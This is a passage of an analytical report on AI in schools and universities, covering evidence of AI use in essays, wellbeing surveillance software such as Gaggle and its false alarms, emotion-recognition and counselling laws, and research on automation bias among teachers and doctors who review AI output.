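Drafts and version histories show how an essay developed. However, some honest students write in one sitting or don't save earlier versions, so a university that wants drafts should tell students before the work is due to keep them. An oral examination tests whether the student understands the essay, but a student who cheated might study it beforehand, and an honest student might be too nervous to explain it, especially in a second language. Invented references are easier to assess because the reviewer can look them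 up, although they don't prove that AI wrote the whole essay.

A proctoring recording is usually better evidence than a detector's score because it shows what set off the flag. The reviewer can see, for example, that a student was talking to her child. The recording may not show why a student keeps looking away from the screen, so the reviewer should ask him before deciding and check whether he has a disability that would explain it.

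### What Ofqual advises

In its April 2026 advice note, Ofqual warns awarding organisations against relying on detection tools alone. It also advises them to consider how well the tools work and how staff interpret the results, and suggests training teachers, examiners and moderators to spot possible misconduct. But it doesn't specify what other evidence is needed before finding against a student, so an organisation could repeat ACU's mistake of counting a flawless but bland style as separate evidence.

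The note also warns that moderators who concentrate on finding AI use may have less time and attention for the rest of their work, such as making sure that schools have marked to the right standard. Ofqual therefore puts much of the emphasis on prevention. Awarding organisations can explain which uses of AI they allow, supervise the work more closely or set tasks that AI does less well. If no proportionate measure would protect an assessment, they may need to remove or replace it. But changes can also make an assessment worse. For example, removing internet access may prevent students from showing the full range of their research skills.

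The University of New England (UNE) in Australia has taken the preventive approach further. It lets students use AI freely in "learning tasks" and uses controlled "assurance tasks" to establish what they can do. UNE therefore no longer needed Turnitin's AI detector and scheduled its removal for 18 February 2026. A university that did the same but held the controlled tasks online would still have to decide who reviews the proctoring flags.

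## Alerts about student wellbeing

Schools look for signs of distress mainly in what pupils write, while universities tend to infer distress from what students do or stop doing. Because a missed alert can lead to a death, the people who receive alerts often have to act before they know much, even though a wrong alert can result in police going to a child's home.

### What the software looks at

The best-known American products include Gaggle, Bark, Lightspeed Alert and GoGuardian Beacon. They scan pupils' activity on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a study that used Bark's data, reports that Bark's tools check emails, documents, web searches, images and video, among other things. When a program finds something worrying, it sends the school an alert with the pupil's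 name and the words or picture that triggered it.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell this monitoring to American schools. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, and the other four didn't explain how their automated alerts worked. Twelve monitored pupils 24 hours a day, wherever they were. Four gave each pupil a "wellness" or "risk" score. The researchers collected this material in the first half of 2024, and companies don't always do what their marketing claims.

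University wellbeing analytics usually rely on records of students' activity, not on what they write. Suppose a student normally goes to most of her seminars, uses the library four times a week and logs into the course site every day. Over three weeks all of this falls to almost nothing, and the system alerts her tutor that she may be struggling. Universities use much the same records to predict who will fail or leave. But a model that predicts withdrawal fairly well may still be poor at recognising distress, because students also stop attending when they take on extra shifts, and some who are very unwell keep turning up. The change was gradual, so the tutor at least has time to ask her about it.

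### Who decides what happens to an alert

When a fifteen-year-old types a line at eleven at night about wanting to die, the school may have only minutes to respond. The software raises an alert under settings that the company and the district chose beforehand, and some settings let it act before anyone has looked. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged pictures by members of a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' Google Drives. The school then called the students in. According to Lurye (2025), in the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, students who had kept backups showed that it was a false alarm.

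Six of the 14 companies have a review team that checks alerts. It's not clear whether Gaggle does. O'Daffer and colleagues found no mention of a review team on its website, but Deepfake Watch, citing the education news site The 74, reports that Gaggle combines AI with human moderators. Gaggle also told schools that it contacts the police "as needed" after hours, so presumably somebody there reads at least the most serious alerts.

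The alert then goes to staff the school has named in advance. One of them has to choose a response, but others may act without that person. Netsweeper and Gaggle may call the police after hours, and six companies offer parents a platform that shows their child's alerts. If the police come, they or a doctor may decide what happens next. Florida's Baker Act, for example, allows the authorities to have people examined against their will if they pose a risk to themselves or others.

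State law can also limit what a school may decide. Since 2023, Tennessee has required anyone who learns of a threat of mass violence against a school to report it to the police immediately. In August of that year, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and that they couldn't speak to their daughter until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

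Gaggle's chief executive said the product is meant to catch problems before they reach the police, and the school system had not used it that way. But people made every decision after the alert, and the messages just before the joke would have explained it. School staff may have thought the law left them no choice, in which case their involvement was hardly meaningful.

### False alarms and missed cases

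The records from Lawrence are the clearest evidence of false alarms. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials classed almost two-thirds of them as nonissues. Homework caused over 200 of the false alarms. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

If about a third of the alerts deserved attention, that isn't a bad rate for such a rare problem. It might be acceptable if each alert led to a private talk with a counsellor, but not if each led to a visit from the police. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The figures don't show how many of those threats would have gone unnoticed without it.

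In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one year, or about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press republished by Value the Markets. Students at an arts school probably write more fiction. The principal's office called in one of them, Bryn, over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

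Polk County in Florida received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts. The software may have found dozens of children in serious danger, or the adults who responded may have been too quick to use the Act. Telling which would require knowing what the doctors concluded and how the children fared afterwards. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember Baker Act examinations as traumatic.

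None of these figures include the pupils the software missed. A school sees the alerts, but it may never hear about a girl who told a friend on her own phone that she wanted to die, or who told nobody. A district could find some missed cases by checking, after each known suicide attempt, whether the pupil's account had produced an alert in the previous weeks. The same check would also show how often staff had received an alert and dismissed it.

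There is very little independent evidence on whether monitoring prevents harm. Herold (2021), in *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*, reported that the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, had concluded that no independent research established that these systems could accurately identify students in crisis. Four years later, O'Daffer and colleagues still described research on whether the products improve outcomes as scarce, and no later evaluation seems to have filled the gap. Independent evidence is also lacking for apps that parents buy. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, a study of users of the phone app MMGuardian, notes that nobody has independently validated the app's alerts.

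Researchers could compare districts that adopted monitoring early with similar ones that adopted it later. Suicide is so rare that even a large study might not detect a real effect on deaths, so they could also measure hospital visits for self-harm, which are more common. They would also need to count police visits, hospitalisations that doctors later judged unnecessary, and pupils who stopped asking for help.

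### Speed and disclosure

An exam board can hold back a doubtful mark while an examiner rereads the script, but a school that holds back an alert has in effect decided to do nothing until someone reviews it. The table shows this choice for an invented district that receives 1,000 night-time alerts a year, 20 of them about pupils in immediate danger. The next morning, a counsellor reads any alert that nobody has acted on and talks to the pupil before calling anyone.

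| Arrangement | In danger, family called at once | In danger, family called within 15 minutes | In danger, reached next morning | Calls to other families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call every family at once | 20 | 0 | 0 | 980 |
| A reviewer reads every alert first | 0 | 19 | 1 | 180 |
| Call at once about the 100 most explicit alerts and review the rest | 15 | 4 | 1 | 195 |
| Leave everything to the counsellor | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

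The third arrangement looks best on these numbers. Compared with reviewing everything first, it reaches 15 pupils sooner but requires 15 extra calls. Calling every family would reach five more pupils sooner but add 785 unnecessary calls. Without the counsellor's morning check, the reviewer's one mistake would go unnoticed. However, a district can't know its own numbers in advance, and a boy in real danger may write something much less explicit than a boy quoting a song.

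The reviewers who can respond fastest also know the student least. A reviewer at the company can read the fifteen-year-old's sentence at eleven at night, but she has never met him and may see only part of the document. His English teacher might know at once that he is writing lyrics, but she is probably asleep. Seeing his earlier work and counselling history would help the company's reviewer judge the alert, but it would also expose them to a stranger.

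Reviewing an alert also differs from reviewing a mark because each additional person who reads a private message intrudes further on the student's privacy, even if that person correctly decides that nothing is wrong. A second examiner does the student no such harm. Newsday reports that the Vancouver records include at least six students who were potentially outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate said that a Gaggle alert about self-harm led a family to learn similar private information about a student. A call home protects most children, but it could endanger one whose parents react badly.

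Records that help a person review an alert can also leak. Gaggle kept screenshots of the activity behind each alert, and Vancouver officials accidentally gave reporters links to them. New West Record's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that anyone with a link could open the screenshots without a password. Some of them showed what students had written about suicide attempts.

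One way to get context quickly is to ask the student. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that asks the student whether it has understood him correctly when its software detects a possible risk. If he confirms a severe problem, the chatbot helps him make a safety plan, directs him to a crisis line, and automatically notifies school staff. If he says no, one of the company's clinical staff reads the conversation within 24 hours. This can keep many false alarms from reaching the school. But a student in danger who doesn't want his school to know has a reason to say no, and 24 hours could be far too long for him.

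### The EU's ban on emotion recognition

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a system that monitors students' attention.

The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as face, voice or gestures. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines do count emotions inferred from keystrokes, at least at work. A school could therefore probably scan what a pupil types for signs of despair, but probably couldn't use the way she types to detect it.

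There is some sense in treating what students write differently from their facial expressions. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, and a pupil's written statement that she wants to die is much better evidence of her state of mind than a frown at a webcam. But the preamble also justifies the ban by the imbalance of power between schools and students, which applies just as much to a program that reads a pupil's diary. Attendance and library records are not biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover most university wellbeing analytics, although the stricter rules on health data may apply.

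The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. As the Commission's guidelines interpret it, therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and general wellbeing monitoring, such as detecting stress or burnout, doesn't qualify. A safety use must protect life or health, and the institution must show an explicit need and limit how long the system runs and whom it covers. A university that used cameras to monitor every student all year for signs of depression would struggle to meet those limits. A harder case is a system that infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent. The guidelines treat this as emotion recognition, but protecting other students from violence is also a safety reason.

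### American laws on AI in school counselling

Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has barred public schools since 1 July 2025 from using AI to perform the mental health duties of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Nevada Department of Education's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional Support Personnel* (2026), a guidance memo, prohibits tasks such as judging from journal entries whether a student is angry or depressed, or scoring a student's likelihood of self-harm, even if a counsellor reviews the result. Staff may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, though a person must check the output for some of these tasks.

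Neither document mentions monitoring software. A counsellor who consulted a "risk" score, which four of the companies offer, would seem to be doing what the memo prohibits. A district might argue that alerting a principal to the word "suicide" is different, because the software only finds the word and people make the assessment. That argument gets weaker as the software gets better at interpreting what pupils mean. The memo also states that "AI should never be used to judge or assess a student's mental state", which, read literally, would cover most current products.

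California's *AB 2148*, which the governor signed on 30 June 2026, is narrower. It defines public school employees, including counsellors, psychologists and social workers, as natural persons. Legislators dropped the bill's original sweeping restrictions on AI in schools and universities over concerns about how they would work, according to EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* (2026). Under the law, a school can't replace its counsellor with a chatbot, but the definition doesn't prevent the counsellor from relying on one.

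Other states have passed laws about AI therapy in general. Illinois acted in August 2025, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more in 2026, including Colorado and Maine. These laws mostly restrict who may provide therapy, so they affect a school chatbot that counsels pupils much more than software that only raises alerts. By contrast, a new Utah law requires schools to provide monitoring of school-managed devices and let parents access it, according to the *K-12 Leader's Guide to State Screen Time Legislation* from Linewize, a company that sells monitoring.

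### The case for monitoring and the case against it

RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) explains that many schools turn to this software because they don't have enough counsellors, psychologists or social workers to notice every pupil who is struggling. A boy who would never approach a counsellor might still search online for ways to die. If an alert leads someone to talk to him kindly, it may save his life, and a false alarm means only a brief, awkward conversation. Even some false alarms may do good. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in Vancouver, said that alerts give her a chance to meet students she doesn't know. On this view, a district that waits for conclusive research is also risking pupils' lives.

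Critics reply that this assumes the response to an alert will be kind, when in Tennessee it was an arrest. The ACLU's *Digital Dystopia* argues that surveillance doesn't keep students safe and displaces measures with better evidence behind them. *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that Lawrence's contract with Gaggle cost more than $162,000. That would probably pay for a counsellor for at least a year. Surveillance also affects students unequally, because a pupil whose only computer belongs to the school has less privacy than one with her own laptop. Critics add that the software flags LGBTQ and disabled students more often. O'Daffer and colleagues treat such bias as a risk but don't measure it.

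Monitoring may also make pupils less willing to write honestly. *Orwell's Classroom*, a report by the campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, describes a 13-year-old transgender student who wrote in a school assignment about a past suicide attempt and the therapy that followed. Gaggle reported him, and school officials "freaked out" about a crisis he wasn't having. He had been trying to be open with a teacher who had asked. A student treated like this might well say less next time, and his classmates might move their conversations to phones that the school can't monitor, so the software would miss more of the pupils it is meant to find.

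How much an alert helps depends mostly on who responds to it. The Future of Privacy Forum says on its site Student Privacy Compass that schools must have enough mental health support and a plan for responding to alerts before they buy the technology. This advice is sensible but hardest to follow for the schools that most want the software, because many of them are buying it to make up for a shortage of counsellors.

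## Automation bias in people who check AI

An examiner, adviser or counsellor who reviews software's output has to notice when it is wrong. Sometimes she lacks the information or time to do so, and sometimes she has everything she needs but accepts the output anyway. Researchers first studied the second problem in aviation and later in other fields, including medicine, and in 2026 a team published a large experiment with teachers.

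### Automation bias and similar errors

Reviewers can misuse a machine's advice in several ways, and correcting one may make another worse. In the examples below, an AI has suggested a mark out of 20.

| Error | What the reviewer does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Accepts the machine's output although other available evidence shows that it is wrong | The AI gives an essay 10 because it has "no conclusion". The teacher can see the conclusion on the last page but leaves the 10. |
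| Anchoring | Lets a number she has already seen pull her own estimate, whoever or whatever supplied it | She would have given 15. After seeing a 10, from the AI or a colleague, she gives 13. |
| Complacency | Checks less because the system has usually been right | After 40 sensible marks she stops opening the essays and misses an absurd mark on the 41st. |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejects good advice because it came from a machine | She lowers a correct 15 to 13 because she doesn't believe software can judge an essay. |
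| Selective acceptance | Follows advice that fits her prejudices and overrides the rest | She accepts a harsh 10 for a boy she thinks lazy but raises the same mark for a girl she thinks clever. |

Automation bias can also make people miss problems. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where someone adopts a wrong output, from errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. An adviser who assumes a student is fine because the system didn't flag them makes an error of omission.

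A university can't diagnose these errors by counting overrides. The teacher in the last row might override the AI as often as a careful colleague, and the university would see the difference only by comparing which students each of them overrides it for. Researchers therefore change one thing at a time. They can show teachers the same wrong mark, telling half that a colleague gave it and the other half that an AI did. If teachers leave more of the error uncorrected when they think it came from an AI, anchoring alone can't explain the difference.

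### The Greek teacher experiment

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, PNAS Nexus, June 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in the subject they taught, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether teachers were told the mark came from a colleague or an AI, and whether it was too low or too high.

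The suggested mark was obviously wrong, because a list under the exercise labelled each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teacher then gave her own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points. The last column of the table gives the average distance divided by 3, which is roughly the share of the error that remained.

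| Fair mark | Who supposedly gave the 5 | Average distance from the fair mark | Share of the 3-point error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Colleague | 1.4 | 46% |
| 8 | AI | 1.6 | 53% |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.9 | 64% |
| 2 | AI | 1.8 | 60% |

The paper's main result is that, when the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with a colleague's name (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). This estimate adjusts for factors such as the teacher's subject, county and experience. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%.

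When the mark was too lenient, the researchers found no significant difference between the labels. The interval ran from −0.63 to 0.41, which doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when they analysed both versions together, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

### How much of this is anchoring

The most worrying figures in the table may be those for colleagues. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 still left almost half of the error uncorrected when it was harsh and nearly two-thirds when it was lenient, although they could see from the list which answers were right. The AI label added a few tenths of a point to an error that was already well over a point. So a school that replaced its AI with a human first marker, and had teachers review the marks in the same way, would keep most of the problem.

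Anchoring on the 5 is the most natural explanation, and Goulas and colleagues also conclude that teachers anchored strongly. But the study can't measure how strongly, because every teacher saw a suggested mark. Some may have given partial credit for wrong answers, or thought that 2 out of 10 would badly discourage a struggling student. Teachers who dislike extreme marks would turn an 8 into a 7 and a 2 into a 3 even without an anchor.

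A comparison group of teachers who saw no suggested mark would help to separate these explanations. The same three researchers planned one for a trial with about 1,500 teachers, registered as *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). One group would mark without AI, another would see an AI's suggested mark, and a third would see the same mark with a short reason. The researchers would also make some suggestions wrong to test whether teachers could tell good advice from bad. Data collection was due to end by January 2026, but the registry lists no results.

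The experiment is also relevant to AI marking of university essays, where researchers have found that marks tend toward the middle of the scale. An AI with a severe form of this fault would give a 5 both to work worth 8 and to work worth 2, as in the experiment. Based on the Greek figures, a reviewer would restore only about half of the marks the good student lost, even with the right answers in front of her.

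### Why teachers deferred, and which ones

After marking the exercise, teachers rated whoever had supposedly given the 5 on ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues then estimated how much of the AI label's effect each rating accounted for. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for about 73% and responsibility for about 47%. The two overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. The researchers suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence and accept a strict mark from an AI that seems competent and accountable. In the lenient version, teachers rated the AI lower than the colleague on all five, which the researchers think made them more willing to correct it.

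I don't find the first half of this convincing. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin in the harsh one, so it is hard to see how they could have deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent. The ratings also came after the marking, so a teacher who had left the 5 unchanged might have rated its source more highly to justify her decision. The paper calls the analysis suggestive.

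The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities, or considered themselves good with technology. It had little or no detectable effect among the others. Teaching experience made no significant difference. Professor Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that the people promoting AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". That might be true, but the evidence is weak, because a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't show that the groups differ. The paper also warns that the uncertainty ranges overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age.

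Scepticism about AI marking doesn't seem to have protected the teachers, as a group, from automation bias. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.0 on average and its ethical acceptability at −1.3. They still corrected less of a harsh error when they believed an AI had made it.

### What a seven-minute survey can't show

The experiment was large, randomised and preregistered, so the effect of the label on harsh marks is probably real for this task. It may not be the same size in a school. The median teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes, in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. Each teacher marked one exercise, no real student received the mark, and nobody would ask the teacher to defend it. A teacher who had to face the student the next morning might have looked harder at the list.

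Real marking is also harder, because nobody has labelled each part of the answer. This could make automation bias worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. The difficulty could instead push teachers to form their own view of the work, since they couldn't just count ticks. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Their sample was also older and better educated than Greek teachers as a whole.

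A single exercise can't reveal complacency either, because complacency takes time to develop. And since all the teachers in a subject saw the same anonymous exercise, the experiment couldn't test for selective acceptance. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a later trial that should. The researchers planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten scripts with randomly assigned student names. A third of the teachers would work without AI, a third could consult an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an AI assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. If teachers accepted harsh advice more readily for some names than for others, they would be using the AI as an excuse for their prejudices. The trial was due to finish in July 2026, but its results don't appear to have been published yet.

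### Whether people and AI do better together

Automation bias wouldn't matter much if reviewers corrected far more mistakes than they let through. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, as a reviewer does.

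People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. This loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which include most marking. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, there was a small gain that might have been due to chance.

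The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. The paper illustrates this with an experiment in which people used an AI that was equally accurate on three tasks. The table shows the results for two of them.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
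| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. Bird-watchers could tell when the software was wrong, but people who could barely recognise a fake review had no basis for overruling it.

This is a problem for anyone who wants human review only until AI improves. Review is most likely to raise accuracy while the reviewer is still a better marker than the software, and she may start to make the marks worse once the software is better. It is unclear whether software already marks essays better than people do. Tests of chatbots on university essays have mostly treated the examiners' marks as the standard, so they couldn't have shown that a chatbot marked better.

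People working with newer AI evidently still do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As of 26 October 2026, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure rests on far fewer results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. I wouldn't conclude that the loss has grown, since the uncertainty ranges of the two analyses overlap.

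Both averages hide enormous variation between experiments, so neither can predict what would happen at a particular exam board.

### Time pressure and experience

Reviewers at schools and universities are usually in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a time limit for half of the images. As in marking, the answer is a number on a scale, so a reviewer can move part of the way towards the AI's answer.

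The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing bad advice, at a rate of about 7%. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI when they were rushed. If the same is true of marking, a board that only counted the wrong marks its hurried examiners accepted could miss the harm, since the number might stay the same while the marks got further from what the students deserved.

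Researchers often measure this kind of reliance by the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moved from her first estimate, divided by how far she would have had to move to match the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An examiner who first gives an essay 12, sees that the AI gave 16 and settles on 14 has moved 2 of the 4 marks towards the AI's score, so the weight she gave it is 0.5. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move about 30% of the way on average. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Taking the midpoint is sensible if two markers are equally good and independent. The examiner goes wrong only if she gives the same weight to advice that she could see was bad.

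More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but experience doesn't fully protect people from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

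The two experiments measured different things, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the pathologists' 7%, though they look far worse. The radiologists had not first rated the same images alone, and the researchers deliberately made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. This early run of correct suggestions may be closer to ordinary life. An examiner comes to trust a marking program in much the same way when it gets her first few hundred scripts right, and she may be checking very little by the time it makes a serious mistake.

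### Training and warnings

Teaching reviewers about AI may not prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases after 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

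The training didn't solve the problem, but it may have helped. The trial couldn't measure the training's effect because it had no untrained doctors to compare with. It also had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may have arisen because correct advice on all six cases helped the other doctors, not because the errors misled anyone.

General warnings don't seem to be enough either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. In one study, participants then researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Everyone in that study received the warning, so people without it might have done even worse. In another study, some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong,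 but not overall. An exam board could try showing the reviewer the best case for a higher mark and for a lower one.

A warning about a specific case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design of the Pakistani trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a red, amber or green light showing how accurate three other AI models judged each recommendation to be. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

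I doubt the traffic light would work as well for essays. It depends on the other models giving a different mark when the first one is wrong, but in the OpRaise study the models agreed with each other more than with the examiners. If they all give 69 to an essay that deserves 75, the light will be green. A reviewer who sees a green light next to a wrong mark could well be worse off than one who sees the mark alone.

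Monash Business School reports that the Greek experiment's research team is developing a training programme for teachers. Professor Megalokonomou said that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her view fits the evidence from the doctors, but nobody has yet shown that such training works on teachers.

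### Explanations and feedback

An AI's errors may be easier to catch if it gives reasons, as many people hope, but that must depend on whether the reasons can be checked. If an AI takes off two marks because an answer "never mentions oxygen", the teacher can look for the word. But she has nothing to check if the reason is that the argument "lacks depth", and the comment may just make the mark seem carefully considered.

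The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, the advantage of people with AI over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. But if most of the advice was good, explanations could produce that gain just by making people accept more advice, including more of the bad advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, describes a randomised experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations didn't fully undo the harm.

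Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for the disappointing results. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Where the AI gave explanations but people got no feedback, people working with the AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people had both, they did 0.30 better, although the range of uncertainty included no gain. None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. I think the idea is plausible enough to test on markers.

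Exam boards are well placed to give reviewers feedback on whether they catch AI errors, because they already mix answers with marks agreed by senior examiners into the marking. A board could pair some of these answers with a wrong AI mark and tell the reviewer immediately afterwards whether she caught the error. This would be much harder for a teacher who reviews a chatbot's marks alone at home, since nobody tells her which of the marks she accepted were wrong. It would be harder still for advisers, who may wait a year for an outcome that their own help has changed.

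## Staff time and the design of review

Schools and exam boards often adopt marking software to save staff time, but checking its marks properly uses up much of the time saved. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word essay takes eight minutes to read. A lecturer who normally spends ten minutes reading and marking it might save two minutes by starting from an AI's mark if she still reads the essay. She would save nine minutes by checking the mark in one, but that isn't enough time to read the essay.

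Williamson presents this as an unsolved problem for exam boards. She cites Schneider and colleagues, who think a person should verify automated marks even though that would make the system much less efficient. They also want people to mark some answers to every new question, because software that did well on last year's questions may do badly on this year's. She also cites Casabianca and colleagues, who warn that an off-the-shelf language model may save less than its buyers hope, because it produces marks easily but gathering evidence that they are valid is slow and expensive.

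Experts could save time by monitoring only the statistics, such as the average mark on each question. This could reveal that the software had started marking one question too harshly, but not that it had ignored the second page of one student's answer.

Spending one extra minute on each of the 17 million exam scripts that students in England produce in a year would take about 283,000 hours, or roughly four hours for each examiner contract. That may be manageable, but a minute isn't long enough to review most essays.

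### Eighty-two answers in 20 minutes

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people with marking experience tried to oversee an AI marker. The researchers, from Saarland University and the University of Freiburg in Germany, ran each workshop with three people. Two groups were computer science students, and two were psychologists who were doing or had finished a doctorate. Each participant received two exercises with 41 answers each, the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given, and a sample solution. They had 20 minutes to check the points, or about 15 seconds an answer.

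The researchers explained to participants that university rules required a person to look for errors, and asked them to think about how they would approach the job in future. Although nobody had told them to re-mark everything, most participants began by marking each answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They soon decided that this was inefficient and that they couldn't finish. Some were frustrated or stressed, while others felt bored or useless. A few felt so responsible that they would have finished the work in their free time.

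Participants then suggested checking only some of the answers, but disagreed about which ones. Some would check unusual answers and those with zero or full points, because they expected the AI to do worst on these. One computer scientist had focused on answers with full points because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and found this more satisfying. Looking for these students is humane, but a university that let reviewers choose what to check might correct far more harsh marks than generous ones.

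The groups also designed their own review screens. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it drew them back into marking everything, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. These changes might make the job more bearable, but they also move the reviewer away from considering each student's work, which UK data protection guidance expects if the marks are not to count as solely automated.

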